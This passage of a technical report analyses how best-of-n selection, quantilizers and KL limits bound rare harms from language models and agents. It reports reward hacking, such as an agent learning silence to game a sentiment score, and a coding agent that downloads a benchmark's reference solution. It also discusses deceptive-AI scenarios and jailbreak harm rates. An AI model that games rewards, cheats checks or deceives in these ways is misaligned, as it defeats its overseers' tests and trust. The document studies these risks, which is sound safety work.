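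| Mistral-7B | −12.1% | +4.2% | +63.7% | +53.2% |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4% | +5.2% | +30.5% | +29.7% |

With the weak reward model, best-of-n made every base model less accurate than using no selection, and the alternative avoided this. With the strong reward model, best-of-n averaged higher than the alternative for all four base models, and for Mistral-7B the gap was far larger than the margin of error. On one GSM8K problem that Huang and colleagues examined in detail, no wrong answer scored as high under ARMO-RM as the best correct ones. Taking the top scorer from a large batch was therefore safe for that problem, and a more cautious rule could only lose accuracy.

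The results on the other question sets were mostly similar but noisier. On MATH, Mistral-7B's accuracy fell by 20 percent with best-of-n and OASST, and rose by 10 percent with InferenceTimePessimism. On MMLU, the margins of error were often larger than the differences.

The comparison favours the new method, because Huang and colleagues picked the best β for it but fixed best-of-n at 8,192 draws. They report that best-of-n performs about as well when n is chosen well. They attribute this to the questions having answers that are either right or wrong. The ideal comparator then samples evenly from the correct answers, which makes it a quantilizer that ranks by true reward, and best-of-n is nearly optimal in that case. They expect their method to have a larger advantage on tasks where quality comes in degrees, such as grading whole proofs, but they didn't test this. A small trial on open-ended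 questions was too noisy to show which method was better.

The practical problem with best-of-n in these experiments is choosing n. The right value depends on the proxy and can differ between questions, and the scores don't show when n is too large.

### When a few errors are enormous

The bound of √(n·ε²) gives no finite limit if ε² is infinite, which can happen when errors have a heavy tail. An error is *heavy-tailed* if the chance that it exceeds t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Incomes and earthquake damage behave roughly like this, and a few very large cases dominate the total.

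Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study how such errors affect training that penalizes KL divergence from the base model. If the errors are light-tailed, loosening the penalty lets the optimal policy reach arbitrarily high true utility. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies get arbitrarily high proxy reward with no more true utility than the base model.

A KL penalty can fail here for the same reason as with the false promises. Raising the share of very rare outputs to x adds only about x times the logarithm of their rarity to the KL divergence. If the proxy's errors have a light tail, an output with twice the error is so much rarer that the logarithm roughly doubles too. If they have a heavy tail, the errors grow much faster than the logarithm, so a policy can get a huge proxy reward with almost no KL divergence.

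The same arithmetic applies to harm. Suppose the chance that a draft costs the shop more than t dollars is 1/t³, for t ≥ 1. The average cost is $1.50, and one draft in 10¹⁸ costs more than a million dollars. Consider a rule that sends a draft that costly once in every 1,000 replies and otherwise leaves the model's replies unchanged. Its KL divergence is 0.034 nats, less than a fifth of the figure for best-of-2, but its expected cost is more than $1,000 per reply. The expected cost of best-of-2 can't exceed $3, whatever the proxy. This is probably the strongest argument for limiting the likelihood ratio rather than the KL divergence.

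The cap is a multiple of the base distribution's expected cost, so it sets no limit when that expected cost is infinite, as it would be if the chance of a cost above t dollars were 1/t.

Even when heavy-tailed errors do no harm, they can make selection pointless. Suppose errors are independent of true quality. Among the very highest scorers, nearly all got there through a giant error, and their true quality is only average. A crude model shows how this plays out. Let true quality follow a normal distribution, and let one draft in 100 have an error so large that it outranks every draft without one. When a batch contains several such drafts, the largest error wins. The average gain in true quality from best-of-n is then:

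- 1.4 standard deviations with ten draws;
- 1.5 with 20 to 25 draws, which is the peak;
- 0.9 with 100 draws;
- practically zero with 1,000 draws.

A 0.1-quantilizer gains 1.6 standard deviations in this model, more than best-of-10. But a 0.01-quantilizer gains nothing, because the top hundredth it draws from consists entirely of drafts with giant errors. Best-of-100 still gains 0.9, since more than a third of its batches contain no such draft. A quantilizer is better when q is well above the share of corrupted outputs, but best-of-n degrades more gradually when the developer has misjudged that share.

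Kwa and colleagues also adapted a search method to measure the tails of actual reward models, and found them consistent with light-tailed error, which is reassuring for those models. But they warn that future sources of reward may well have heavy-tailed errors, because heavy-tailed quantities are common in real applications. A score based on profit or on how many people share a post would be a likely example.

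### Choosing at random, with a bias towards high scores

One response to overoptimization is to stop always taking the top-scoring draw. Soft best-of-n, which Verdun and colleagues studied, draws n candidates as usual and then picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(score/T), where T is a temperature. When T is near zero, the method behaves like ordinary best-of-n, and when T is very high, it ignores the scores and returns a plain sample. The developer can therefore keep a large batch and raise T to optimize the proxy less strongly.

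*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* calls this kind of restraint *hedging*. It introduces HedgeTune, an algorithm that searches for the best value of a method's parameter, such as the number of draws. In its experiments, hedging reduced reward hacking and gave a better trade-off between reward and distance from the base model, with little extra computation. Such tuning needs some measurements of true quality, because the proxy's scores alone can't show where true quality starts to fall.

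Soft best-of-n still returns one of its n draws, so the cap of n applies to it. The actual risk from an exploit at the top of the ranking can be much lower. Suppose a batch contains nine honest drafts that score 4 and a false promise that scores 5. At a temperature of 1, the shop sends the false promise 23 percent of the time, whereas best-of-10 always sends it.

This protection depends on the size of the scores, while best-of-n and quantilizers use only their order. If the false promise scored 14 instead of 5, soft best-of-n would send it more than 99.9 percent of the time. A random pick from the best two of ten would send it half the time with either score. Soft best-of-n is therefore a reasonable defence against a proxy that slightly overrates its top scorers, but a poor one against heavy-tailed errors.

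### Should a selector throw away the top of the ranking?

If the highest scorers are the most suspicious, a quantilizer could skip the top thousandth of the base distribution and sample from the next tenth. Its cap would still be 10, because it would still spread its choices over a tenth of the base distribution.

Skipping the top thousandth of outputs means taking in another thousandth at the lower edge, so average true quality rises only if the outputs at the edge are better than those at the top. In the shop, a draft at the lower edge is worth about 4.50 dollars and a false promise loses 95. If the top thousandth is all false promises, discarding it gains a 0.1-quantilizer almost a dollar per reply. If it is all honest drafts worth five dollars each, discarding it costs half a cent per reply. On these figures, the precaution is worth taking even if the shop sees only a 1 percent chance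 that the top is full of false promises.

The standard quantilizer proof gives no reason to discard the highest scorers, because its bound on expected cost holds for the worst possible arrangement of costs. If a rule excludes the top thousandth and samples from the tenth below it, the worst case is that the harm lies in that tenth. The bound stays the same and the average score drops slightly, so the case for discarding the top has to rest on evidence about the particular proxy.

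That evidence is hard to get for a quantilizer. Finding where the top thousandth begins takes several thousand drafts for each question. If five drafts in a thousand were exploits, discarding the top-scoring one in a thousand would still leave most of them.

A variant of best-of-n returns the second-highest scorer. If drafts with false promises outscore all others, the shop then sends one only when the batch contains at least two. The second-best of 21 draws has the same average quantile as the best of 10, 0.909, and by this report's own calculation its cap is 7.9 instead of 10. If one draft in a thousand contains a false promise, the second-best of 21 sends one in 0.02 percent of replies, about a fiftieth of the rate for best-of-10, but it requires roughly twice as many draws.

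The advantage shrinks quickly as exploits become more common. If one draft in 20 contains a false promise, taking the second-best of 21 sends one 28 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for best-of-10. If the harmful drafts lie between quantiles 0.8 and 0.9, taking the second-best is worse: it sends a harmful draft 31 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for best-of-10.

Huang and colleagues' results suggest that the value of avoiding the highest scorers depends on the proxy. With OASST, accuracy declined at large n, which suggests that a rule that avoided the very top scorers would have helped. With ARMO-RM, the highest scorers were usually correct, so the same rule would have discarded some of the best answers.

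## What if the base distribution is not safe?

If the base distribution isn't safe, neither best-of-n nor a quantilizer can guarantee safe results, because each only limits expected harm to a multiple of the base's own. Suppose one base output in 10,000 is harmful. In a million requests, best-of-64 then returns at most 6,400 harmful outputs on average, compared with 100 without selection. If the harmful outputs score above all others, the average is about 6,380. To keep best-of-64 to one harmful output in a million requests, a developer needs a base that produces at most one in 64 million.

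### Hard tasks

A low rate of harm can still be too high if success is also rare. Suppose a developer asks a model for a program that passes a demanding test suite. One output in 1,000 passes, and one output in 100,000 passes by harmful means, such as removing a security check that makes the task difficult. Harm looks rare in the base distribution, but 1 percent of the passing programs are harmful.

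Drawing more programs and choosing at random among those that pass can't lower that share. If the score also rewards speed, and the programs without the security check run faster, drawing more programs raises the share. The table assumes that programs that fail the tests do no harm.

| Draws | Returns a passing program | Harmful, if the choice among passing programs is random | Harmful, if the score prefers harmful programs |
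|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | practically 100% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 1.0% | 63% |

A 0.001-quantilizer returns a harmful program 1 percent of the time in either case, because it chooses at random from the top-scoring thousandth. That rate can fall below 1 percent only if the score ranks harmful programs below honest ones.

Harder tasks can greatly raise the share of passing programs that are harmful. If only one output in a million passes honestly, while one in 100,000 still passes through a harmful shortcut, 91 percent of the passing programs are harmful. A more capable model can lower the share even if its rate of harmful outputs stays the same. If one output in 100 passes, and one in 100,000 passes through a harmful shortcut, the share is only 0.1 percent.

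*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of agents, explains the appeal of quantilizers with a heap of apples. If only one apple in a large heap is rotten, a randomly picked apple is very likely safe, even though nobody has inspected it. Selecting for a hard task leaves only a small heap, and the share of rotten apples in it may be much higher.

### Three kinds of base distribution

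Quantilizers assume a base distribution made up of what trusted people actually do. These people only need to be trusted not to cause the harm in question. For example, a shop's staff may write clumsy replies but never promise a delivery they know is impossible. Staff can't write a thousand replies to every customer, though, so in practice the base distribution has to come from a model.

A model trained to imitate trusted people has a different distribution of replies from theirs, because it makes mistakes they don't. Suppose these people never make a particular false promise, but the model makes it once in 1,000 replies. Best-of-64 selection from the model can then send that promise in up to 6.4 percent of replies, even though selection from the people's own replies would never send it.

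Most language models also learn from far more than trusted people's writing. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) uses the term *alignment prior* for the distribution over aligned and misaligned behaviours that a base model draws from when it takes on a persona. If the training text mostly portrays AI systems as misaligned, a model that plays an AI assistant may be more likely to misbehave. A prompt can only partly correct this because, as *Quantilizers and Generative Models* points out, a model asked to write as a good person may write as somebody who merely thinks he is good.

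Best-of-n usually starts from a post-trained model, which developers have already optimized for a proxy. This can make the model safer. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes alignment training as pushing undesirable responses into the tails of the output distribution. If post-training lowers the share of harmful replies from one in 100 to one in 10,000, best-of-64 with the post-trained model returns a harmful reply at most 0.64 percent of the time, which is less than the original model's 1 percent without selection.

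But post-training can also make an exploit of the proxy more common. If post-training makes an exploit 1,000 times as likely, best-of-64 can make it 64,000 times as likely as it was in the original model, and the cap limits only the factor of 64 that comes from selection. Further rounds of training can multiply the likelihood again. The reward model also probably fails to recognize the harmful outputs that remain after post-training, so ranking candidates with the same model may do little to remove them.

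### Does more power always mean less safety?

Jermyn argues that a quantilizer gives up safety whenever it gains power. The argument starts with a model that, without selection, writes what a good person would do. Under this base distribution, the model is very unlikely to take over the world, but it is also very unlikely to solve hard problems in quantum chemistry. Selection strong enough to make it likely to solve those problems could also make it likely to take over the world.

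He describes two ways this could go wrong. The model might write as someone more capable than any existing person, who could do more damage, even by accident. For example, a brilliant biologist might invent something very useful that also makes it easier to engineer pandemics. Or the model might write as a deceptive AI pretending to be a capable and good biologist. A proxy that scores only the research would rate this output as highly as the real biologist's work.

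The deceptive AI is an example of the problem with hard tasks. If honest research of the required quality appears once in 1,000 outputs and a deceptive imitation once in a billion, only about one in a million of the outputs selected for quality will be deceptive. The danger is greatest for research that no human has come close to producing. The model may then be more likely to write as an imagined AI than as an imagined human, and nobody knows how the probabilities of honest and deceptive research compare.

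A commenter replied that quantilizers were meant to be safer than systems that don't start from a generative model, such as maximizers, when the training distribution is safe and the task doesn't need much filtering. The commenter said they were never meant to make generative models safer. This is a fair account of their purpose. Using best-of-64 limits expected cost for a developer who would otherwise maximize the score. But if a developer already offers the model without selection, adding best-of-64 provides no safety guarantee and in the worst case makes harm 64 times as frequent.

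Another commenter proposed raising the base's ability gradually. The model would learn from its own outputs, so its imitations of a fairly good biologist would improve over time, and nobody would have to ask for a superhuman one. Jermyn thought this might be better than asking directly, but he didn't find it very comforting, because a model could change continuously from an average human imitator into a dangerous one.

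Taylor's paper describes a variant that might escape the trade-off. In "targeted-impact" quantilization, as MIRI calls it, designers require the system to have little impact only in a restricted domain that they specify. Jermyn couldn't see where the improvement came from, since the variant seemed to him to use the same algorithm. In any case, his argument is about the guarantee, not the actual rate of harm, which can fall as performance rises if the proxy ranks harmful outputs low.

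### Staying close to an imitator

An imitator's mistakes matter more when a system searches for ways to exploit them. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) study agents that maximize a reward while keeping their KL divergence from a model that imitates trusted people below a limit. They argue that this limit gives little protection in unfamiliar situations.

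The problem arises partly because training measures the difference between people and the imitator in the wrong direction. It penalizes the imitator heavily for ruling out things people do, but hardly at all for giving a small probability to things they never do. If people never take some action and the imitator takes it once in 1,000 times, the imitator's divergence from people, measured over what people do, is only about 0.001 nats. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator, but its divergence from people, measured over what the agent does, is infinite.

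Better training would shrink such errors in familiar situations. For unfamiliar ones, Cohen and colleagues prove that even an ideal imitator must leave room for behaviour its teachers would never show. Their ideal imitator considers every computable hypothesis about how people act and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Each extra bit of program halves the weight. The proof then runs as follows:

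1. Take any hypothesis about how people act, and change it so that people act as before until some event happens for the first time, and pursue the agent's reward from then on.
2. The changed program is longer by some number of bits, D, which is enough to describe the event, the reward, a target for how much reward to get, and a search procedure.
3. Before the event, the original and the changed hypothesis make identical predictions, so no amount of training data can tell them apart.
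4. When the event happens, the changed hypotheses together still have at least 1/2ᴰ of the imitator's total weight. The imitator therefore gives any course of action at least 1/2ᴰ of the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it.

An agent with a KL limit of D bits can imitate people until something simple and unprecedented happens, and then pursue nearly the highest possible reward. More training data helps only because it leaves fewer simple events that are unprecedented. According to Cohen and colleagues, as the data grows, the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

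#### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral played the student. A second model rated how positive the student's replies sounded, and the agent's reward was the sum of these ratings. A fixed KL budget for the whole conversation limited how far the agent could diverge from what Mixtral would have written as the teacher.

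With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty message from the teacher led to an empty reply from the student, which the rating model scored as neutral, giving a steady reward of 0.5. The agent used much of its budget on the first few messages, after which silence was the natural continuation of the pattern and used almost none. It also dropped the blank lines between messages to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, it moved towards the same behaviour with moderate success.

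GPT-3.5-turbo, used as a judge, rated Mixtral's own teaching above the 20-nat agent's in 89 percent of comparisons and above the 10-nat agent's in 85 percent. Making the conversation twice as long with the same total KL budget didn't make the silence less frequent. A low KL divergence per word is therefore a poor sign of safety, because one early change can alter everything that follows.

The experiment supports the claim that a learning agent can, with only a small KL penalty, steer an imitator into simple behaviour that people would hardly ever show. It doesn't test what happens after an unprecedented event or, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, whether policies with nearly maximal reward are usually simple. Their theorem concerns an ideal that no real model can compute, so its relevance to language models depends on how closely those models' training resembles the ideal.

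#### Does the argument apply to a cap?

The theorem covers a cap on the likelihood ratio as well as a KL limit. The inequality in the last step of its proof holds for each course of action separately, so the reward-seeking policy's likelihood ratio never exceeds 2ᴰ. A cap of 2ᴰ or more therefore doesn't rule that policy out.

Best-of-64 can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 64, or 2⁶, and six bits are too few to describe an event, a reward and a search procedure. If the imitator gives a dangerous course of action a probability of one in a million, applying best-of-64 once to whole courses of action can raise this to at most 64 in a million. A rule that matched only the KL divergence of best-of-64 could raise it far more, as it could with the rare false promises.

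The silent teacher example shows the same difference. An agent with a budget of 10 nats can always fall silent only if the base distribution falls silent in at least one of about every 22,000 conversations. If the base falls silent at exactly that rate, choosing the best of 64 complete conversations would produce silence at most 0.3 percent of the time.

But both methods still cap an action's probability at a multiple of the imitator's probability, not the trusted people's. If the imitator might take an action that those people never would, no finite cap holds relative to them. Cohen and colleagues' objection to the base distribution therefore applies to best-of-n and quantilizers too, though best-of-n makes the imitator's errors at most n times as likely, and a quantilizer at most 1/q times.

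#### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator, which keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about what people would do and gives each action the lowest probability it has under any of them. If the false promise has a probability of 2 percent, 1 percent and zero under three plausible models of the shop's staff, the imitator gives it zero. The imitator's probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability it asks a person for help.

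As long as the truth is among the plausible hypotheses, this pessimistic imitator never makes an action more likely than the trusted people do. Cohen and colleagues use this to restore the KL limit, and the same step restores the cap (original arithmetic). If a system draws n candidates from the imitator, discards any that ask for help and returns the best of the rest, no action is more than n times as likely as it is for the trusted people. If every draw asks for help, the system must ask for help.

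The exact method is intractable, and Cohen and colleagues know of no practical approximation. They think a group of models might be a step towards one, but they are reluctant to recommend it where catastrophe is possible, because all the models might miss the same hypothesis.

### Estimating rare harm before deployment

To use the bound, a developer needs to know how often the base distribution produces harmful outputs, and ordinary testing can rule out only fairly high rates. If 10,000 outputs contain no harm, the developer can be 95 percent confident only that the rate is below about three in 10,000. With best-of-64, the bound is then 1.9 percent. Showing that the rate is below one in 64 million would take about 190 million harmless outputs.

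Searching directly for harmful outputs doesn't solve this problem, because the bound depends on how probable they are. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that finding a failure is different from estimating its probability.

#### Forecasting from the worst test queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from small tests to large deployments. They estimate each test query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's answer shows some unwanted behaviour. They then take the ten highest probabilities, fit a straight line to how these grow with the number of queries (on a suitable logarithmic scale), and extend the line. With a test of 1,000 queries, they can forecast the highest elicitation probability among 100,000.

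Tests of the method on Claude models mostly used requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. Of the forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86 percent were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all test sizes, 72 percent were that close, and the method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time. A simpler method that fitted a log-normal distribution to all the queries underestimated it 72 percent of the time.

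Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence rather than the probability of any harmful answer, because that takes much less computation. The forecasts also depend on users asking the same kinds of questions as the testers did, and an attacker may ask different ones.

A forecast for the worst query is useful because the cap applies to each query separately. An average harm rate of one in 10,000 might mean that 1 percent of queries produce harm 1 percent of the time and the others never do. Best-of-64 can produce harm in up to 47 percent of answers to the risky queries. The average over all queries would still be below 0.5 percent, but a user who had found a risky query could keep asking it.

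#### Measured rates

More recent measurements show that harmful answers are often rare rather than absent. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 plainly worded harmful requests to five small, safety-trained open models. For each request, they first generated one answer by always taking the most likely next word, then sampled 10,000 answers. The table gives the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer.

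| Model | One answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A model judged which answers were harmful, and even rare mistakes matter at this scale. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would find apparent harm in 63 percent of requests, even if the model being tested never gave a harmful answer. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge isn't that unreliable everywhere, but some of the increase may still come from its mistakes.

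Sampling 10,000 answers per request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues developed an estimate that needs fewer samples. They change the model's internal activations to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often. They sample from this version and weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. With 500 samples, the method could estimate harmful-answer rates of about one in 10,000. It needs access to the model's weights, and the experiments covered only single questions to models that don't reason before answering.

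The results also show that rewording a question can greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. When asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4 had an estimated probability of about one in a million of answering harmfully. For the most dangerous of 25 rewordings, the estimate was 19 percent. With 64 draws, the probability of selecting a harmful answer to the original question is at most about six in 100,000. For the reworded question, a batch of 64 would almost certainly contain a harmful answer, and the score alone would determine whether one was selected.

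The developer could also use the estimate that takes less computation to find how often best-of-n would return a harmful answer, without assuming the worst about the score. The developer would find the quantile u of each harmful answer's score under the original model, then multiply that answer's weight by n·uⁿ⁻¹, its likelihood ratio under best-of-n. This extension is this report's own arithmetic and assumes that no two answers have the same score.

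### When selection lowers harm

Best-of-64 makes an output more likely only if it is in the top 6.4 percent of the ranking. A harmful output at quantile 0.99 becomes 34 times as likely, while one in the middle of the ranking is almost never selected. Selection therefore lowers harm if the proxy scores harmful outputs low enough to keep nearly all of them out of the top few percent.

Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, show how much the result of selection depends on the score. They fine-tuned six small models on safety reasoning written by seven stronger ones, pairing each small model with each stronger one, and then chose one of eight answers to each harmful request. The next table gives the average change in the rate of harmful answers, compared with taking a single answer, on three standard sets of harmful requests.

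| How the answer was chosen | DAN | WildJailbreak | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | +1.5% | −0.3% | +2.6% |
| By perplexity | +26.2% | +31.8% | +8.0% |
| By self-certainty | +46.2% | +75.5% | +87.2% |
| By distance from the original model | −28.2% | −31.3% | −35.4% |

Perplexity and self-certainty measure how confident the model is in its answer. They can help to pick correct answers in mathematics, but here they ranked harmful answers higher. The score in the last row measures how much the fine-tuned model's internal state at the end of an answer differs from that of the same model before fine-tuning, and answers with larger differences rank higher. Harmful answers tended to leave the two states similar, which suggests that these answers were left over from the original model.

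After a further stage of reinforcement learning, selecting by this distance still reduced harmful answers by 22 to 48 percent. Before that stage, it also lowered performance by 7.6 percent on grade-school mathematics and 11.4 percent on general knowledge questions, which is more than the "minimal" loss the abstract mentions.

A proxy that recognizes most harm may still rank some harmful outputs highly, and best-of-n selects these more often as n grows. Suppose 20 percent of a model's outputs are harmful. The proxy ranks nine tenths of these below everything else, but ranks the remaining tenth, or 2 percent of all outputs, above everything else. Best-of-3 lowers the rate of harm from 20 to 6.5 percent. The rate rises to 15 percent with eight draws, and with 12 it is higher than without selection. If the proxy instead ranked the unrecognized harmful outputs the same way as harmless ones, the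 rate would approach 2.4 percent as n grew.

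## Does the bound survive repeated selection and agents that act?

The bound holds if selection happens once, over complete sequences of actions. If a system selects again at every step, each selection can multiply the bound by n. Ten rounds of best-of-4 can make an outcome about a million times as likely as it was under the base distribution. Quantilizers have the same weakness, as Taylor herself pointed out. Agents bring another problem, because discarding a run doesn't undo any changes it made to the world.

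### Choosing twice

Taylor's example has two separate games. In each, the player names a number between 0 and 1 and receives that amount, and the base distribution picks all numbers with equal probability. A 0.125-quantilizer that plays each game separately always names two numbers above 0.875. The base distribution produces such a pair once in 64 tries on average. If only these pairs cause harm, quantilizing each game separately makes harm 64 times as frequent, although 1/q is only 8.

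The player could instead rank pairs of numbers by their total and quantilize once. The top eighth of pairs have totals of at least 1.5. This group contains all the harmful pairs, so harm becomes eight times as frequent, but harmful pairs still make up only an eighth of the group.

Quantilizing each choice separately gives a higher average total, 1.875 compared with 1.67. But a quantilizer over pairs with a cap of 64 would average 1.88. Separate quantilization has the higher total only because it allows a much larger cap than someone who set q to 1/8 would expect.

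Best-of-n behaves the same way. Suppose the shop sends two emails about each late parcel, and one draft in ten of either email offers a refund. A customer who gets both offers can claim twice. Without selection, this happens to 1 percent of customers. If drafts with an offer score highest, choosing the best of eight drafts for each email raises the figure to 32 percent. If the shop instead writes its 16 drafts as eight pairs and sends the best pair, the figure is at most 7.7 percent.

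### Harm that lies in a pattern

Taylor's other example is more extreme. An AI system buys or sells one share every minute, and the base distribution chooses between the two at random. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1. After a million minutes, it runs the file as a program. If the trades happen to encode a dangerous AI, the computer starts that AI.

No single trade does any harm, and each has a base probability of 50 percent, so selection can at most double its probability. The system can still be more than twice as dangerous as random trading, because the harm comes from the whole sequence of trades. Random trading produces any particular program of that length with a probability of one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. A selector that chose among 20 draws every minute to write the program would succeed 39 percent of the time.

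There is no reason to expect an ordinary trading score to favour that pattern, and Taylor didn't expect independent quantilization to produce it. She thought quantilizing separate decisions independently was usually safe. But the example shows that the assumption of additive costs can fail badly, and she left open whether some weaker assumption would permit independent quantilization while ruling out such cases.

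#### When costs do add up

If costs are additive and the decisions don't affect one another, the bound for a single decision also holds for any number of decisions. Each decision costs on average at most n times what it would cost without selection, so the total does too. In the shop, 1,000 unselected replies to 1,000 different customers cost an average of 100 dollars in false promises. With best-of-10, they cost on average at most ten times as much, or 1,000 dollars.

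The total harm from many decisions may not equal the sum of the harms from each one, even when the decisions are independent. Suppose a newspaper runs a damaging story if five or more of a business's 1,000 daily customers receive a false promise. Without selection, 0.1 percent of customers receive one, and the story runs on 0.36 percent of days. If best-of-10 raises the rate of false promises to 0.996 percent, the story runs on 97 percent of days, about 267 times as often. A business that can absorb occasional mistakes but not many at once should therefore calculate the risk for the whole day.

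### Choosing whole runs or single actions

An agent's run is everything it does on a task, together with the responses it gets. If a developer keeps the best of n independent runs, each whole run counts as one output, and the cap is n. This cap covers harm from a single action or from a pattern spread over many actions. If the stock-trading system chose the best of 20 complete trading records, the dangerous program would be at most 20 times as likely as under random trading.

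Selecting an action at every turn gives a much larger bound, by the same summing argument as before (original arithmetic). Suppose the agent chooses among four candidate actions at each of ten turns. If it also followed up every action it rejected, drawing four more candidates after each, it would produce a tree of 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, complete runs. Each of these runs, taken by itself, follows the base distribution. The run the agent actually makes is one of them, so it can't cost more than all of them together. Its expected cost is therefore at most 1,048,576 times the base's, although the agent generated only 40 candidate actions.

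For n candidates and T turns, the cap is nᵀ. Selection comes close to it only if the harm requires a particular, rare action at every turn. But the increase can be large in less extreme cases. Suppose harm requires ten steps in a row, the agent would take each step a quarter of the time without selection, and the selector always favours the harmful step:

| Selection | Share of runs that end in harm |
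|---|---|
| None | 1 in a million |
| Best of 4 whole runs | 4 in a million |
| Best of 4 actions at each turn | 2.2% |
| Best of 8 whole runs | 8 in a million |
| Best of 8 actions at each turn | 35% |

If one action can do all the damage, the number of turns has much less effect on how much selection can multiply the risk. Suppose one candidate action in 10,000 deletes important data, regardless of what the agent did before. Over 40 turns, an agent without selection deletes the data in 0.4 percent of runs. With best-of-4 at each turn, the figure is at most 1.6 percent. The factor is still about four because one bad choice is enough to cause the harm. If the harm requires three bad choices, the factor can be as high as 4³, or 64.

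Even when costs add across turns, the factor can exceed n for an agent, because its earlier choices affect the situations it faces later. For example, a careless command does far more damage if the agent chose on the previous turn to work on the live database instead of a copy. Selection at the later turn raises expected cost in that situation by at most a factor of n, but earlier selection may already have made the situation much more likely.

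The larger cap also gives less reassurance about imitators. Best-of-64 adds at most six bits of selection, too few to specify the kind of reward-seeking policy that Cohen and colleagues worry about. Best-of-4 at each of 41 turns can add 82 bits. Nobody knows whether 82 bits are enough to specify such a policy in a real model, but the cap alone no longer rules it out.

#### A bound that doesn't grow with the number of turns

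Vanessa Kosoy extended quantilizers to agents that move between a finite number of states, each with a fixed but unknown penalty. The expected penalty then depends only on how much time the agent spends in each state, with later time usually counting for less. The cap becomes the largest ratio of the time the agent spends in a state to the time a trusted reference policy spends there.

This ratio needn't grow with the number of turns. If a warehouse robot spends 5 percent of its time near fragile goods under the reference policy, the ratio for that area is at most 20 however long the robot works, because no policy can spend more than 100 percent of its time there. Kosoy also gives an efficient algorithm for finding the policy that best balances reward against the cap, if the designer knows how actions lead from one state to another.

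The bound is usable for a small, well-understood environment, but it helps little with a language model agent. Bhandari and colleagues treat the agent's whole history as its state, as is common for such agents. Turn-level selection can make a particular ten-turn history up to n¹⁰ times as likely as it would be without selection, so with these states Kosoy's ratio can be as large as the cap from the tree. A developer could group histories into a few broad states, but the penalty would then have to depend only on the group.

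### What turn-level selection did to coding agents

Bhandari and colleagues tested turn-level selection on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, with four attempts at each task. The candidate actions came from one of two generator models, Qwen3.6-35B or the larger K2-Horizon-375B. Kimi-K3 or DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, both stronger than the generators, did the selecting. Averaged over the two selectors, these shares of attempts succeeded:

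| Generator | No selection | Best-of-4 at each turn | Best-of-8 at each turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon-375B | 73.3% | 77.9% | 76.7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 47.5% | 52.8% | 55.2% |

Choosing between two candidates gave about the same results as no selection. The number of turns fell by about 40 percent with four candidates and by about half with eight, but the models still generated 3.6 to 8.7 times as much text per attempt.

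The gains came because, at every turn, the selectors tended to choose actions that edited files or ran tests over actions that only read files, and seldom let an agent repeat a command that had just failed. With K2-Horizon, far fewer attempts ran out of room for the agent's history, while the share of wrong submissions hardly changed. Most of the improvement with Qwen came from fewer wrong submissions.

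One failure shows how an early choice can affect later turns. The task was to merge user data from three files and report conflicts under the labels source_a, source_b and source_c. Without selection, Qwen passed all four times. With eight candidates, Kimi-K3 chose one whose script used the labels a, b and c, because that candidate also ran its script immediately. Five others used the correct labels but didn't run their scripts. In later turns, the agent fixed a crash and checked the report against its own wrong labels. Kimi-K3 then chose the only candidate that submitted the work, and the attempt failed.

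#### Did the agents cheat more?

If selection at every turn came close to its cap, rare shortcuts would become common. Bhandari and colleagues had another model search all 2,300 successful attempts for cheating, such as copying the reference solution or exploiting the program that checks the result. It flagged 4 of the 430 attempts without selection (0.9 percent) and 13 of the 1,870 with selection (0.7 percent).

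This is good evidence against a large increase in cheating on these tasks. The selectors were meant to find real progress, while the cap describes the worst that any selector could do. But with so few cases, the results can't rule out a doubling of the rate, and a shortcut that occurs once in 10,000 attempts would probably not have appeared. The check also left out unsuccessful attempts, in which an agent might have done damage without passing the test.

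One of the 13 cases followed the pattern that makes turn-level selection risky, in which each step looks like progress from the agent's current position. At turn 21 of an ambiguous task, the selector chose an action that tried to reach the benchmark's public code repository, reasoning that the source code probably defined the expected answer. Over the next few turns, it chose actions that downloaded the repository and read the reference solution.

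A separate analysis of 36 hard tasks used a judging model to look for 28 kinds of bad behaviour. Under selection, the share of attempts with unapproved risky actions rose from 3 to 4 percent with K2-Horizon and fell from 10 to 3 percent with Qwen, but neither change was statistically significant.

Bhandari and colleagues also prove that turn-level selection improves an agent's expected reward if the actions it chooses are, on average, at least as good as the generator's usual ones in the situations the selecting agent reaches. This condition is hard to check in advance because selection changes which situations the agent reaches. It also concerns only task reward, not harms that the reward leaves out.

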